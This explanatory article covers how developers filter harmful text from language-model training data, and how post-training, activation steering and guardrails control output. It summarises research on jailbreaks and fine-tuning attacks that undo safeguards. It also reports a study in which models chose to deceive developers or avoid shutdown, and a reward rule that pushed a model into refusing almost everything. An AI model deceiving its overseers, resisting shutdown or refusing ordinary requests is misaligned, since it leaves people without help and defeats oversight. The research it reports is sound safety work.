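# Filtering Harmful Text from Language Models and Relying on Curated Sources Such as Wikipedia

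## How a language model gets its text, and where text is removed

A language model is a computer program that predicts which words come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, which learn from enormous collections of writing, much of it from the open web. Some of that writing is hateful, violent or pornographic, and a model trained on it can produce more like it. Developers therefore delete some of the text before training, train the model to avoid certain answers, check what it produces, and favour sources they trust, especially Wikipedia. People disagree about whether the deletions make the finished model less offensive, whose writing is lost, whether Wikipedia deserves the trust, and who should decide what is acceptable.

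### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining. The developer splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct tokens slightly more likely next time. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure that European law requires, puts the model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. If a user enters the opening lines of a racist pamphlet, the base model will probably write more of the pamphlet.

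In post-training, the developer trains the base model to answer questions, using sample conversations and people's ratings of competing answers. The ratings push the model towards the kind of answer that raters liked. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists three kinds of post-training material for Gemini 3 Pro: instruction examples, human preferences, and data for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the training software rewards the good ones.

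The two stages differ greatly in the amount of text involved, which affects how carefully it can be filtered. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, note that pretraining has far more candidate text than the later stages, so its filters must use little computation per document. One popular tool, fastText, classifies about 1,000 documents a second on a single processor core. At that rate, one core would need roughly eight years to process the main public archive of web pages once. Checking each page with anything like human care would take vastly more computation, so developers mostly use word lists and small statistical classifiers.

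### One web page, from the archive to the answer

That archive, Common Crawl, has collected pages since 2008. In November 2023 it held around 250 billion and was growing by three to five billion a month. Suppose one of its pages belongs to a clinic and explains how to avoid sexually transmitted infections.

A clinic's web page can reach a model only if the developer chooses a source that includes it. Google trained BERT (2018) on Wikipedia and a collection of books, so its training text included no clinics' websites. Most later developers have drawn on the wider web. OpenAI names Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, as a source for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) also lists it for Claude Opus 5.

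Developers then filter the text. The order of the filters varies, but according to Albalak and colleagues, developers usually start with those that need little computation and remove a lot of text. Several of these filters have nothing to do with harm. Keeping only pages that a classifier rated as probably English removed 61.7% of the web pages from Dolma, an openly documented training collection. Other filters remove near-copies of pages already in the collection, or pages with fewer than five sentences.

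A URL filter can remove the clinic's page before any program examines its text. RefinedWeb, the collection used to train the Falcon models, excludes websites on a blocklist and pages whose URLs contain listed words.

Blocklists filter pages by the words they contain. To make C4, a widely used collection drawn from Common Crawl, Google researchers removed every page containing any entry from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The word "sex" is on that list, so this rule removes the clinic's page. The RefinedWeb team argued that such lists remove too much legal and medical writing.

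If the developer uses no blocklist, the page still has to pass one or more classifiers, programs that score a text and drop it if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. A toxicity classifier would probably keep the clinic's page, since it contains no insults. A quality filter might drop it if it is only a list of symptoms and opening hours. The developer then decides how much weight to give each source in the final mixture, often favoring books and Wikipedia, and pretraining begins.

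Post-training can teach the model to withhold some of what it learned, but it doesn't delete any pages from the training data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company used post-training to set stricter limits on sexual content for users it knows or believes to be under 18. A teenager who asks about the clinic's subject may therefore get a more guarded answer than an adult would.

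The last filter is the guardrail, a separate model that checks prompts or answers while the chatbot is in use. OpenAI mentions such classifiers as a layer on top of the model's own refusals. If a guardrail blocks an answer, the user never sees it, even if the model learned it from a harmless page.

The stages up through pretraining determine what a model learns, and post-training and guardrails then control how it uses what it has learned. Much of the dispute over filtering is about whether it is better to intervene before or after the model has learned from the text.

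### Harm filters and quality filters

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of classifier, harm filters and quality filters, by what the developer has to define. A harm filter removes only the text the developer has defined as harmful, whereas a quality filter removes everything except the text the developer has defined as high quality.

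Harm filters and quality filters differ most on unusual text. A harm filter keeps a page of odd dialect, computer code or specialist notes unless something in it looks offensive, but a quality filter may well discard the same page because it is unlike the examples. Longpre and colleagues scored different kinds of writing with a quality classifier that Google had used for its own models, and biomedical papers, academic writing and code all received low scores.

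For GPT-3, its 2020 model, OpenAI trained a small classifier to tell a reference corpus from raw Common Crawl. The reference corpus consisted of English Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The classifier then scored every page, giving higher scores to pages that looked more like the reference corpus. The team kept a page if a random number was greater than one minus its score, so top-scoring pages always passed and a few low-scoring ones did too. They added the randomness because no reference corpus contains every kind of good writing. "Quality" in this method means resemblance to the reference corpus, and the classifier did not check whether a page was true or decent.

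Language models can be used to select good text or to filter out harmful text. Albalak and colleagues describe one team that trained a simple language model on Wikipedia and counted paragraphs of web text as good if the model predicted them well. Another team trained a model on pornographic and harmful text and treated pages as clean if the model predicted them badly.

Evidence from Longpre and colleagues suggests that filtering text for quality does little to remove toxic or sexual content. They measured C4 and the Pile, an open collection from 22 sources, and found that documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than documents with low toxicity scores. High-quality and low-quality text differed little in profanity or sexual content. Books probably explain much of this, since they are well edited and many contain swearing and sex.

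### What a toxicity score measures

In this field, "toxic" usually means that a program gave a text a high score. Researchers most often cite Perspective API, a program from Google's sister company Jigsaw. Its makers collected comments from online forums and asked annotators to mark those that contained profanity, insults, threats or attacks on someone's identity. They then trained a classifier to predict these marks. The classifier returns a number from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely).

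That number is the classifier's estimate of how likely people like the annotators would be to object to a comment, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that a comment is worse than one scoring 0.6. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier marks some neutral text as toxic and reflects the values of the people who labelled its examples. When they call a document toxic, they mean only that the classifier marked it as toxic. They still prefer the classifier to word lists, which earlier research found much less accurate.

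Albalak and colleagues describe every filter as a function *v* that assigns each text *x* a number, and a rule that turns the number into a decision. A toxicity filter with threshold *t* keeps *x* if *v(x)* is no higher than *t*, so a lower threshold removes more text. Perspective's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on what the user wants. When Longpre and colleagues tried several thresholds on a version of C4 without the blocklist, 0.9 left 95% of the text, 0.7 left 86%, 0.5 left 76% and 0.3 left 61%. A developer who chose 0.3 would therefore remove about eight times as much text as one who chose 0.9, though both would be following the documentation.

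The same arrangement works for other harms. In a 2025 experiment on dangerous technical knowledge, Anthropic scored each pretraining document for harmfulness, removed those that scored above a threshold, and varied the threshold to trade safety against usefulness.

### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) made the broadest count of developers who filter text, in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, by reviewing 55 technical reports on English-language models. They started from public leaderboards, searched each report for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "hate", and followed references to further papers. They also mention 47 reports and 13 additional papers, which makes 60, and do not explain the difference. They sorted the filtering they found into eight strategies.

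| Strategy | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Uses only collections that researchers already trust | BERT |
| Document seeding | Picks web pages by a rule of thumb, such as links with at least three Reddit upvotes | GPT-3 |
| Quality-based | Drops pages too unlike a reference corpus | GLaM |
| Toxicity classifier | Drops text that a classifier scores as harmful | OLMo |
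| Rule-based | Applies blocklists and similar rules | T5 |
| URL blacklist | Drops pages from listed websites | Falcon |
| Human-in-the-loop | Has people choose websites or label examples | BLOOM |
| Safety policy | Applies its own internal policy | Gemini |

Authoritative sources, document seeding and quality-based selection do not remove text for being harmful, although Stranisci and Hardmeier present all eight approaches as ways to reduce harm. The safety-policy group also includes Llama 3, whose developer, Meta, detected toxic text but left it in and used the information at a later step.

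Ten more models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and the 2023 Claude, are listed in the row for reports that mention no strategy. At least the GPT-4 entry looks doubtful, since Albalak and colleagues cite that model's report as an example of filtering by word list.

The survey's main historical finding is that developers have become less open about how they filter text. Developers of early models such as BERT took no steps against harmful text. A second group described their filters in detail and released the results for others to examine. Google's researchers, for example, published C4 both with and without its filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier found mostly generic statements in recent reports. For Gemma, Google wrote that it used "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content" and gave few other details. The open collections Dolma and RedPajama are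 exceptions.

The two researchers also conclude that developers have lost interest in filtering before pretraining and now rely on post-training. Their evidence for this is weaker, because it comes from what companies chose to publish, and a company can filter heavily without writing about it.

Reports from 2026 fit the pattern of shrinking disclosure. For GPT-4o (2024), OpenAI had named hateful content and violence among the material it filtered out. The GPT-6 Astra card has one sentence on data filtering, which mentions personal information but no category of offensive text. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic described "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Google has disclosed somewhat more. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, lists safety filtering and quality filtering separately and names pornographic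 and violent content. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for information on training data.

The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that this duty exists mainly to help people exercise rights such as copyright and data protection. The official form also has a question about the removal of illegal content, but this leaves out a lot of racist and misogynistic text, which is legal. OpenAI writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, but it gives no word list or threshold. Anthropic's one-sentence answer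 lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking".

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave the 39 summaries mostly C grades for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. The lab, at Trinity College Dublin, has since found more, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* page lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one. Outsiders therefore cannot check which words, scores or thresholds decided what went into the models that most people use. Most of what researchers know about the effects of filtering comes from open collections such as C4, the Pile and Dolma, and from smaller models they trained themselves.

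## The case for removing harmful text before training

A base model learns by predicting text, so it learns to write the kinds of text it has read, including abuse. Post-training can teach the model to hold the abuse back, but people who want harmful text removed from the pretraining data argue that the ability stays in the model and someone may bring it out again. They argue that a model that never read abuse would not have this ability.

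Base models can produce harmful text with little prompting. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had six base models continue 10,376 snippets from web pages, each cut at a point where a harmful continuation seemed likely. GPT-4o marked nearly 10% of the finished texts as harmful even when the opening was unrelated to any harm. When the opening was already harmful, the figure was 76%. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4o judged the opening and continuation together, so a harmful opening could be enough to get the whole text marked as harmful.

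The claim that post-training hides abilities without removing them is based on attackers' ability to recover them. Some attackers write jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals. Others fine-tune the model, training it further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Developers of open-weight models publish these, so anyone can try it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier attempts to build lasting safeguards into such models and found that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undid them.

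Fine-tuning can break a model's safeguards even when the person doing it means no harm. When O'Brien and colleagues trained a model further on ordinary Wikipedia text, one of the best post-training safeguards quickly stopped working. Companies that keep their weights private can add guardrails, but Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that people find low-effort jailbreaks for those too. Rathi and Radford conclude that once a base model has an ability, developers will find it extremely hard to remove.

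### Word lists and where they come from

The simplest way to act on this argument is a blocklist, such as the one Google's researchers used to make C4. This kind of filter doesn't count matches or look at the surrounding words, so it removes a page that quotes one listed word as well as a page full of them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) includes an audit of what the C4 list removed.

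Shutterstock, a company that sells stock photographs, wrote *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* to filter its autocompletion and recommendations, not for use with language models. In its notes to the list, the company explains that it decides what to include by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and it admits that the answer is subjective and varies between cultures and languages.

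That question is sensible for a search box, because users can still type a word the box doesn't suggest. But a training filter that uses the same list removes every page containing a listed word, including pages where a doctor or novelist had good reason to use it.

Other developers have similarly borrowed lists. OSCAR, a multilingual collection drawn from Common Crawl, uses a list of about 3.7 million adult sites and addresses that is usually used to control internet access in schools, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which uses its own list of 4.6 million web domains, reports that commonly used lists wrongly included popular blogging platforms and pop-culture sites. Each wrong entry removes every page on the site.

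Lists are fast enough to filter billions of pages, and anyone who reads the list can work out exactly why a page was removed, which they couldn't learn from a classifier's score.

### Discussing a harm and committing it

A word list can't distinguish a suicide-prevention page from one that recommends methods, since both contain the same words. Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft built a classifier to make that distinction. It labels a page "safe" if it has nothing to do with a harm, "topical" if it discusses one, and "toxic" if it promotes or commits one. The "toxic" label therefore describes a page's purpose, whereas a Perspective score estimates how readers would react to the page. The labels cover hate and violence, sexual content, self-harm, illegal activity, and what they call ideological harm (misinformation and political radicalisation).

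The team wrote a long prompt telling GPT-4o how to sort a page, and checked its answers against 491 pages that two in-house experts had labelled. Running GPT-4o on the whole web would cost far too much, so the team had it label three million pages and used about 250,000 of those to train HarmFormer, a small model with 149 million parameters. HarmFormer reads up to 1,024 tokens of a page and classifies it separately for each kind of harm.

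GPT-4o's labels were also used to estimate how much harmful text the collections contain. A million of the pages came from raw Common Crawl, a million from C4, and a million from FineWeb, a newer open collection that, like C4, had been filtered.

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss a harm | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| Promote or commit a harm | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
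| of which sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| of which hateful or violent | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

C4 was filtered with the blocklist, and its share of harmful sexual pages is less than a quarter of Common Crawl's, but its share of hateful and violent pages is no lower. Pornography is easier for a list to catch because it tends to use recognisable words, whereas an essay arguing that some race is inferior may contain no listed words. The comparison is rough because C4's other filters removed many shopping pages, which raises the share of everything else, and because GPT-4o missed about four in ten of the hateful or violent pages that the experts had marked.

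HarmFormer has the same weakness. Judged against GPT-4o's labels for the test pages, it was right about 92% of the pages it flagged as sexual, and it found 88% of the sexual pages. For hate and violence the figures were 59% and 44%, so it missed more than half of those pages. Most of its false alarms, across all the harms, were reports that described a hateful or violent incident without endorsing it. Mendu and colleagues had not yet trained a language model on the filtered text, so their work doesn't show how much cleaner such a model's answers would be.

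### Why an accurate filter can remove mostly harmless pages

Harmful pages are rare, so a filter with even a small error rate on harmless pages can remove more harmless pages than harmful ones. Suppose 2% of a collection of 1,000,000 pages are harmful, which is close to the rate that Mendu and colleagues measured in C4. A filter that catches 80% of the 20,000 harmful pages and wrongly flags 3% of the 980,000 harmless ones would remove 16,000 harmful pages and 29,400 harmless ones. About 65% of the removed pages would be harmless.

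Let *p* be the share of pages that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless pages that it wrongly flags. The harmless share of what it removes is then *f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *rp*), which rises as *p* falls. If 0.3% of pages are hateful or violent, and the filter catches 44% of them, as HarmFormer did, but wrongly flags the same 3% of harmless pages, then 96% of the pages it removes are harmless. The 3% is invented, and HarmFormer's own rate may well be lower. But its 59% precision on hate comes from a test set in which the team deliberately reduced the number of safe pages, so its precision on the open web would probably be lower.

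Supporters of filtering can accept these figures. In the example, the harmful share of the collection falls from 2% to about 0.4%, and the developer loses only 3% of the harmless pages, from a supply of billions. Whether that is worthwhile depends a lot on whose 29,400 pages are lost, and the example is based on the assumption that errors are spread evenly.

Developers can also choose whether a filter errs toward removing harmless text or keeping harmful text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scored text with two classifiers and used the higher score because the priority was to catch unsafe text, which also flags more harmless text. A developer who would rather keep harmless text can use a word list only to flag pages, then let a classifier decide which to remove.

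### Evidence from dangerous knowledge

The strongest evidence that filtering works concerns biology. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to make open-weight models that contained little knowledge of biological weapons, even after someone tried to add it through further training. Their proxy for dangerous knowledge was WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on subjects such as how viruses mutate and how scientists modify them.

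They used a language model to compile a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects. Documents with fewer than two of the terms passed, and these made up about 92% of the pretraining documents. For the main 500 billion tokens of training text, the researchers deleted the rest, preferring to remove too much rather than too little. For the last 50 billion tokens, they compared two methods. The word list alone removed 9.4% of documents. Using a classifier to recheck the flagged documents cleared nearly half of them, which reduced the share removed to 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training.

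They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered text. When the test presented each answer separately, so that a model couldn't guess by comparing them, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Filtering barely changed their scores on general knowledge and common sense. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they still scored higher than the researchers wanted, and circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, lowered scores slightly more.

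Filtering did better when the researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the forbidden biology, over some 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as those with post-training safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. The researchers think good training text would be harder to get, since the WMDP documents and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

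Filtering the training data gives no protection when the harmful information is in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when the researchers supplied the abstract of a relevant paper with the question, so a chatbot with web search could look up much of what the filter had removed. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

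Deleting whole documents can also discard a long, useful article because of one dangerous sentence, and it can miss dangerous text on a page that looks harmless. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to be dangerous, so they tried to train models with knowledge of biology but not of medicine.

Deciding which tokens are medical is the hard part, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can often name, such as references to health. They picked 600 medical features and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. Then they extended the marking to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They used these labels to train a classifier small enough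 to run over a whole pretraining collection. In one version of the experiment, the marked tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In another, a blank placeholder replaced them.

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models. When they replaced medical tokens with placeholders, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was around one-thirtieth. Both methods reduced the largest models' scores to roughly chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering also slightly reduced performance in biology, but caused no measurable loss in other subjects.

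A model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject filtered from its training data, but how well it learns depends on the filtering method. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusing other questions. The model trained on whole-document filtering refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

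### Whether this carries over to hate and misogyny

There is reason to doubt that the biology results apply to misogynistic remarks, because such remarks contain very little information. A model can't guess how to modify a virus, but it can put together a sentence calling women too emotional to be judges from words and grammar that appear on millions of harmless pages. O'Brien and colleagues raise this doubt themselves. They tested models from *Safety Pretraining*, whose developers had filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. The filtered models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour, and prompts containing several examples of such behaviour still elicited it.

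O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works on knowledge because knowledge is precise and comes from few documents, whereas toxicity and the willingness to go along with harmful requests need no precise knowledge. Rathi and Radford offer a related explanation, which is that their filtered models had hardly seen medical vocabulary and could refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. A model trained without toxic text has still seen all the words in other settings, so it can't use unfamiliarity to decide what to refuse. Direct trials of toxicity filtering are the proper test of these ideas, and their results are mixed.

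Knowledge and attitude are not entirely separate. Some hateful material consists of particular facts or inventions, such as coded slurs, forged quotations and the details of conspiracy theories, and a filter could plausibly prevent a model from learning these. But the model would then be worse at recognising them when a user brought them up.

Hacking is a useful comparison because it draws heavily on ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot noticed that its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was getting steadily better at breaking into software, though nobody had trained it to do so. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security-related text in mid-training, a late phase of training on selected material, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. In October 2026, Moonshot removed both from the model's training and kept the general coding tasks.

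Moonshot's test asks a model to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. One likely reason is that general coding practice teaches most of what a hacker needs. Another is that Moonshot made the cuts after K3's initial pretraining was complete; Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of K3. If hateful writing draws on ordinary language in the way that hacking draws on ordinary code, removing the worst examples may have a similarly limited effect.

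Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report more favorable evidence for filtering in *Alignment Pretraining*, where removing text did change how a model tends to behave. They asked whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. They used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent machines and other non-human minds, which cut 9.3% of the pretraining data. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them "misaligned", such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered text.

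The same team got a much larger effect by adding text. When they left the collection unfiltered and mixed in about 1% of invented documents in which AI systems behave well, the rate fell to 9%, and it was still 9% after post-training. A model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI was less misaligned after the same post-training than one trained on the ordinary mixture, which suggests that bad examples don't always do lasting damage.

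This filter would be hard to copy for misogyny. Tice and colleagues could remove nearly everything about AI and still have a usable collection, which no developer could do with text about women. The filter would have to separate hostile pages from others on the same subject, which is where HarmFormer did worst. A model's choices between two written options are also an imperfect guide to how it talks. Chen (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried predicting which post-training examples would cause misbehaviour and removing them. The resulting models mostly did better on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

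*Safety Pretraining* combines removal with rewriting. To avoid losing historical and scientific facts along with the harmful text, it rewrites harmful passages to keep the information and explain why the original could do damage.

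## The case for keeping the text and controlling the output

Some researchers think developers should leave harmful text in the training data and control what the model says, rather than remove or rewrite the text. They argue that a model has to know hate speech to recognise it.

A content moderator checking comments for coded slurs needs a model that can recognize them, and a teacher preparing a lesson on Nazi propaganda needs one that can explain it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that removing toxic text makes training data less varied and leaves the model with an incomplete picture of the world. They point out that people often cause offence because they don't know all the ways a remark can be offensive, and suspect that the same is true of models. They also cite Longpre and colleagues' finding that models trained on toxicity-filtered text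 were worse at identifying toxic text.

The people who build safety filters rely on models that can write abuse. Alibaba's Qwen team needed examples of harmful answers to train its guardrail, Qwen3Guard. The team's safety-trained chat models rarely wrote any, so it used a base model instead, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a guardrail for Taiwan whose harmful examples also came from a model without the usual refusals.

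Controlling the output is also more flexible. A pretraining filter affects every later use of the model, but output limits can be different for a homework helper for children and a research tool for historians that run on the same model. A developer can also change a badly set limit without repeating pretraining.

### Post-training on rated answers

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on sample conversations that pair a harmful request with the refusal they want. The model learns to predict the refusal as it would any other text. Developers then refine its behaviour with ratings from people or from another model.

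An experiment by the Qwen team shows how much the rating rule matters. The team had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write eight answers to each of a large set of harmful prompts. The team dropped prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because those prompts give the model nothing to learn from. The first rule gave an answer one point if Qwen3Guard classified it as safe and zero otherwise. Training with this rule raised the share of answers that WildGuard, another organisation's guardrail, classified as safe from 64.7% to 100%. But it also raised the share of refusals from 12.9% to 96.6%, since refusing is an easy way to earn the point.

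The second rule used a separate model's helpfulness score, *h*, and gave each answer this reward:

- the lower of −10 and *h* if the answer was unsafe
- the lower of −5 and *h* if it was a refusal
- *h* in all other cases

Under this rule, a refusal is better than a harmful answer but usually worse than a safe, useful one. Refusals fell to 5.3%, and WildGuard still classified 98.1% of the answers as safe. A larger Qwen model that the team used as a second judge classified 86.5% as safe, so the size of the improvement depends on the judge.

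### Activation steering

Activation steering alters a model's internal activity while it writes, without changing its weights. Li, Chen and colleagues tried it on a model with about a billion parameters that they had trained on C4. They applied the method to the model's attention heads, which pass information between the words of a text.

1. The researchers ran 8,960 short texts, which people had labelled as toxic or harmless, through the model and recorded the activity of each head as a list of numbers.
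2. For each head they trained a probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in which the activity differs most clearly between toxic and harmless texts.
3. They chose 30 heads whose probes were among the most accurate.
4. While the model wrote, they shifted the activity of those heads away from the toxic direction.

In simplified form, steering replaces a head's activity *x* with *x* − *αv*, where *v* is a vector of length one that points towards toxicity and *α* sets the strength of the steering.

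Steering has side effects because a model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap. The overlap between two directions *u* and *v* is |*u* · *v*|, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they lie on the same line. If the toxic direction overlaps by 0.5 with the direction of a harmless concept, shifting the activity by *α* along the toxic direction also shifts it by half of *α* along the harmless one.

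The model's loss, its average error in predicting ordinary web text, measures the side effects. The toxicity figures below are Perspective scores out of 100 for the model's continuations of prompts from two public sets.

| Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
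| Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |

Strong steering cut toxicity by more than half, but it also raised the loss, which means the probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by about a quarter on average. Simply instructing the model to be respectful lowered the first toxicity score to 32.1 and hardly changed the second.

Li, Chen and colleagues think filtering makes this trade-off worse. If a model has seen little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may overlap more with directions for other things, which would make steering less precise. They report that adding a modest amount of toxic text to pretraining made steering more effective, though their models were tiny by current standards.

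### How a guardrail reaches a verdict

A guardrail is usually a language model that its developer has trained further to classify text. One example is MD-Judge, whose full instructions are public on OpenSafetyLab's *MD-Judge for Salad-Bench* page. It receives the user's prompt, the chatbot's answer and a list of six kinds of harm, with what an answer should not do and what it can do under each. For example, an answer should not promote hate against a group, but it can discuss the effects of toxic content for educational purposes. MD-Judge then writes "safe" or "unsafe" on one line and, if the answer is unsafe, the kind of harm on the next.

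Meta's guardrail model works much like a toxicity classifier. According to the *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card, the probability that the model's first word is "unsafe" can serve as a score. A developer can then choose a threshold.

The developer also chooses whether to check prompts, answers or both. Checking the prompt catches a problem before the model writes anything, while checking only the answer gives the model a chance to respond well to a bad prompt. In some of Meta's internal tests, described in *Llama Guard 4 12B*, checking prompts reduced harmful output more than checking answers did, but it also led to more refusals. One version of Qwen3Guard checks each token as the model produces it, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

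OpenAI trains its own models to refuse some requests and adds guardrails on top. It also lets other developers use one of its classifiers for free. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories and explains that the classifier returns a separate score for each, so a developer can block threats and let milder insults through. Under its definitions, abuse aimed at chess players counts as harassment rather than hate, and the sexual category excludes sex education, so a clinic's advice on sexually transmitted infections should pass.

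Like HarmFormer, this classifier detects sexual content better than hate. OpenAI reports an average precision across all thresholds of 0.95 for sexual content and 0.79 for hate, where 1 is perfect.

### Three lists of harms

Guardrails differ partly because their makers wrote different lists.

| | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Meta | Shanghai AI Laboratory and partners | Alibaba |
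| Categories | 14 | 6 broad, 66 narrow | 9 |
| Verdicts | Safe, unsafe | Safe, unsafe | Safe, controversial, unsafe |
| Hateful text | Demeans or dehumanises people for traits such as race or sex | Promotes hate or violence, or represents a group unfairly | Falls under "unethical acts", along with stereotypes, insults and offensive language |
| Political text | False information about elections and voting | Includes campaign materials, manipulation of public opinion and historical revisionism | Deliberate falsehoods about governments, history or public figures |

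*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) traces Llama Guard's list of hazards to Meta's usage policy. According to Meta's model card, however, Llama Guard 3 uses a list of 13 hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium, plus one that Meta added, the misuse of tools that run code. Meta adopted the shared list because it is hard to compare guardrails fairly when each follows its own policy.

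The 66 narrow categories behind MD-Judge come from *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a large set of test questions. They include gender stereotyping, hate speech, multi-level marketing and traffic offences. The developers used them to sort training examples, but MD-Judge's standard instructions list only the six broad categories.

Alibaba's "controversial" label is meant for text whose harmfulness depends on the context or on a company's policy. To assign it, the Qwen team split the training data in half and trained two versions of the guardrail on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, which made one version stricter than the other. Both versions then classified the other half of the data, and the team labeled a text controversial if the two results differed. The label therefore identifies text near the guardrail's own boundary between safe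 and unsafe. People may or may not disagree about that text, because the team didn't ask them.

A developer using Qwen3Guard can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). Neither mode suits every purpose. F1 measures a classifier's accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100, combining the share of harmful texts it finds with the share of its flags that are correct. On Aegis, a public test set with a strict definition of harm, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On a more permissive test set from OpenAI, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

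### The same sentence under each guardrail

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues ran about 308,000 sentences from Common Crawl through all three guardrails. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 between Llama Guard and MD-Judge and 0.30 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard.

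One of the sentences describes how someone examining a wart scrapes off a little skin to look for blood clots. Llama Guard and MD-Judge passed it. Qwen3Guard labeled it controversial under "unethical acts", although it doesn't seem to fit the written definition of that category. A chatbot could therefore use the sentence with Qwen3Guard in loose mode but not in strict mode.

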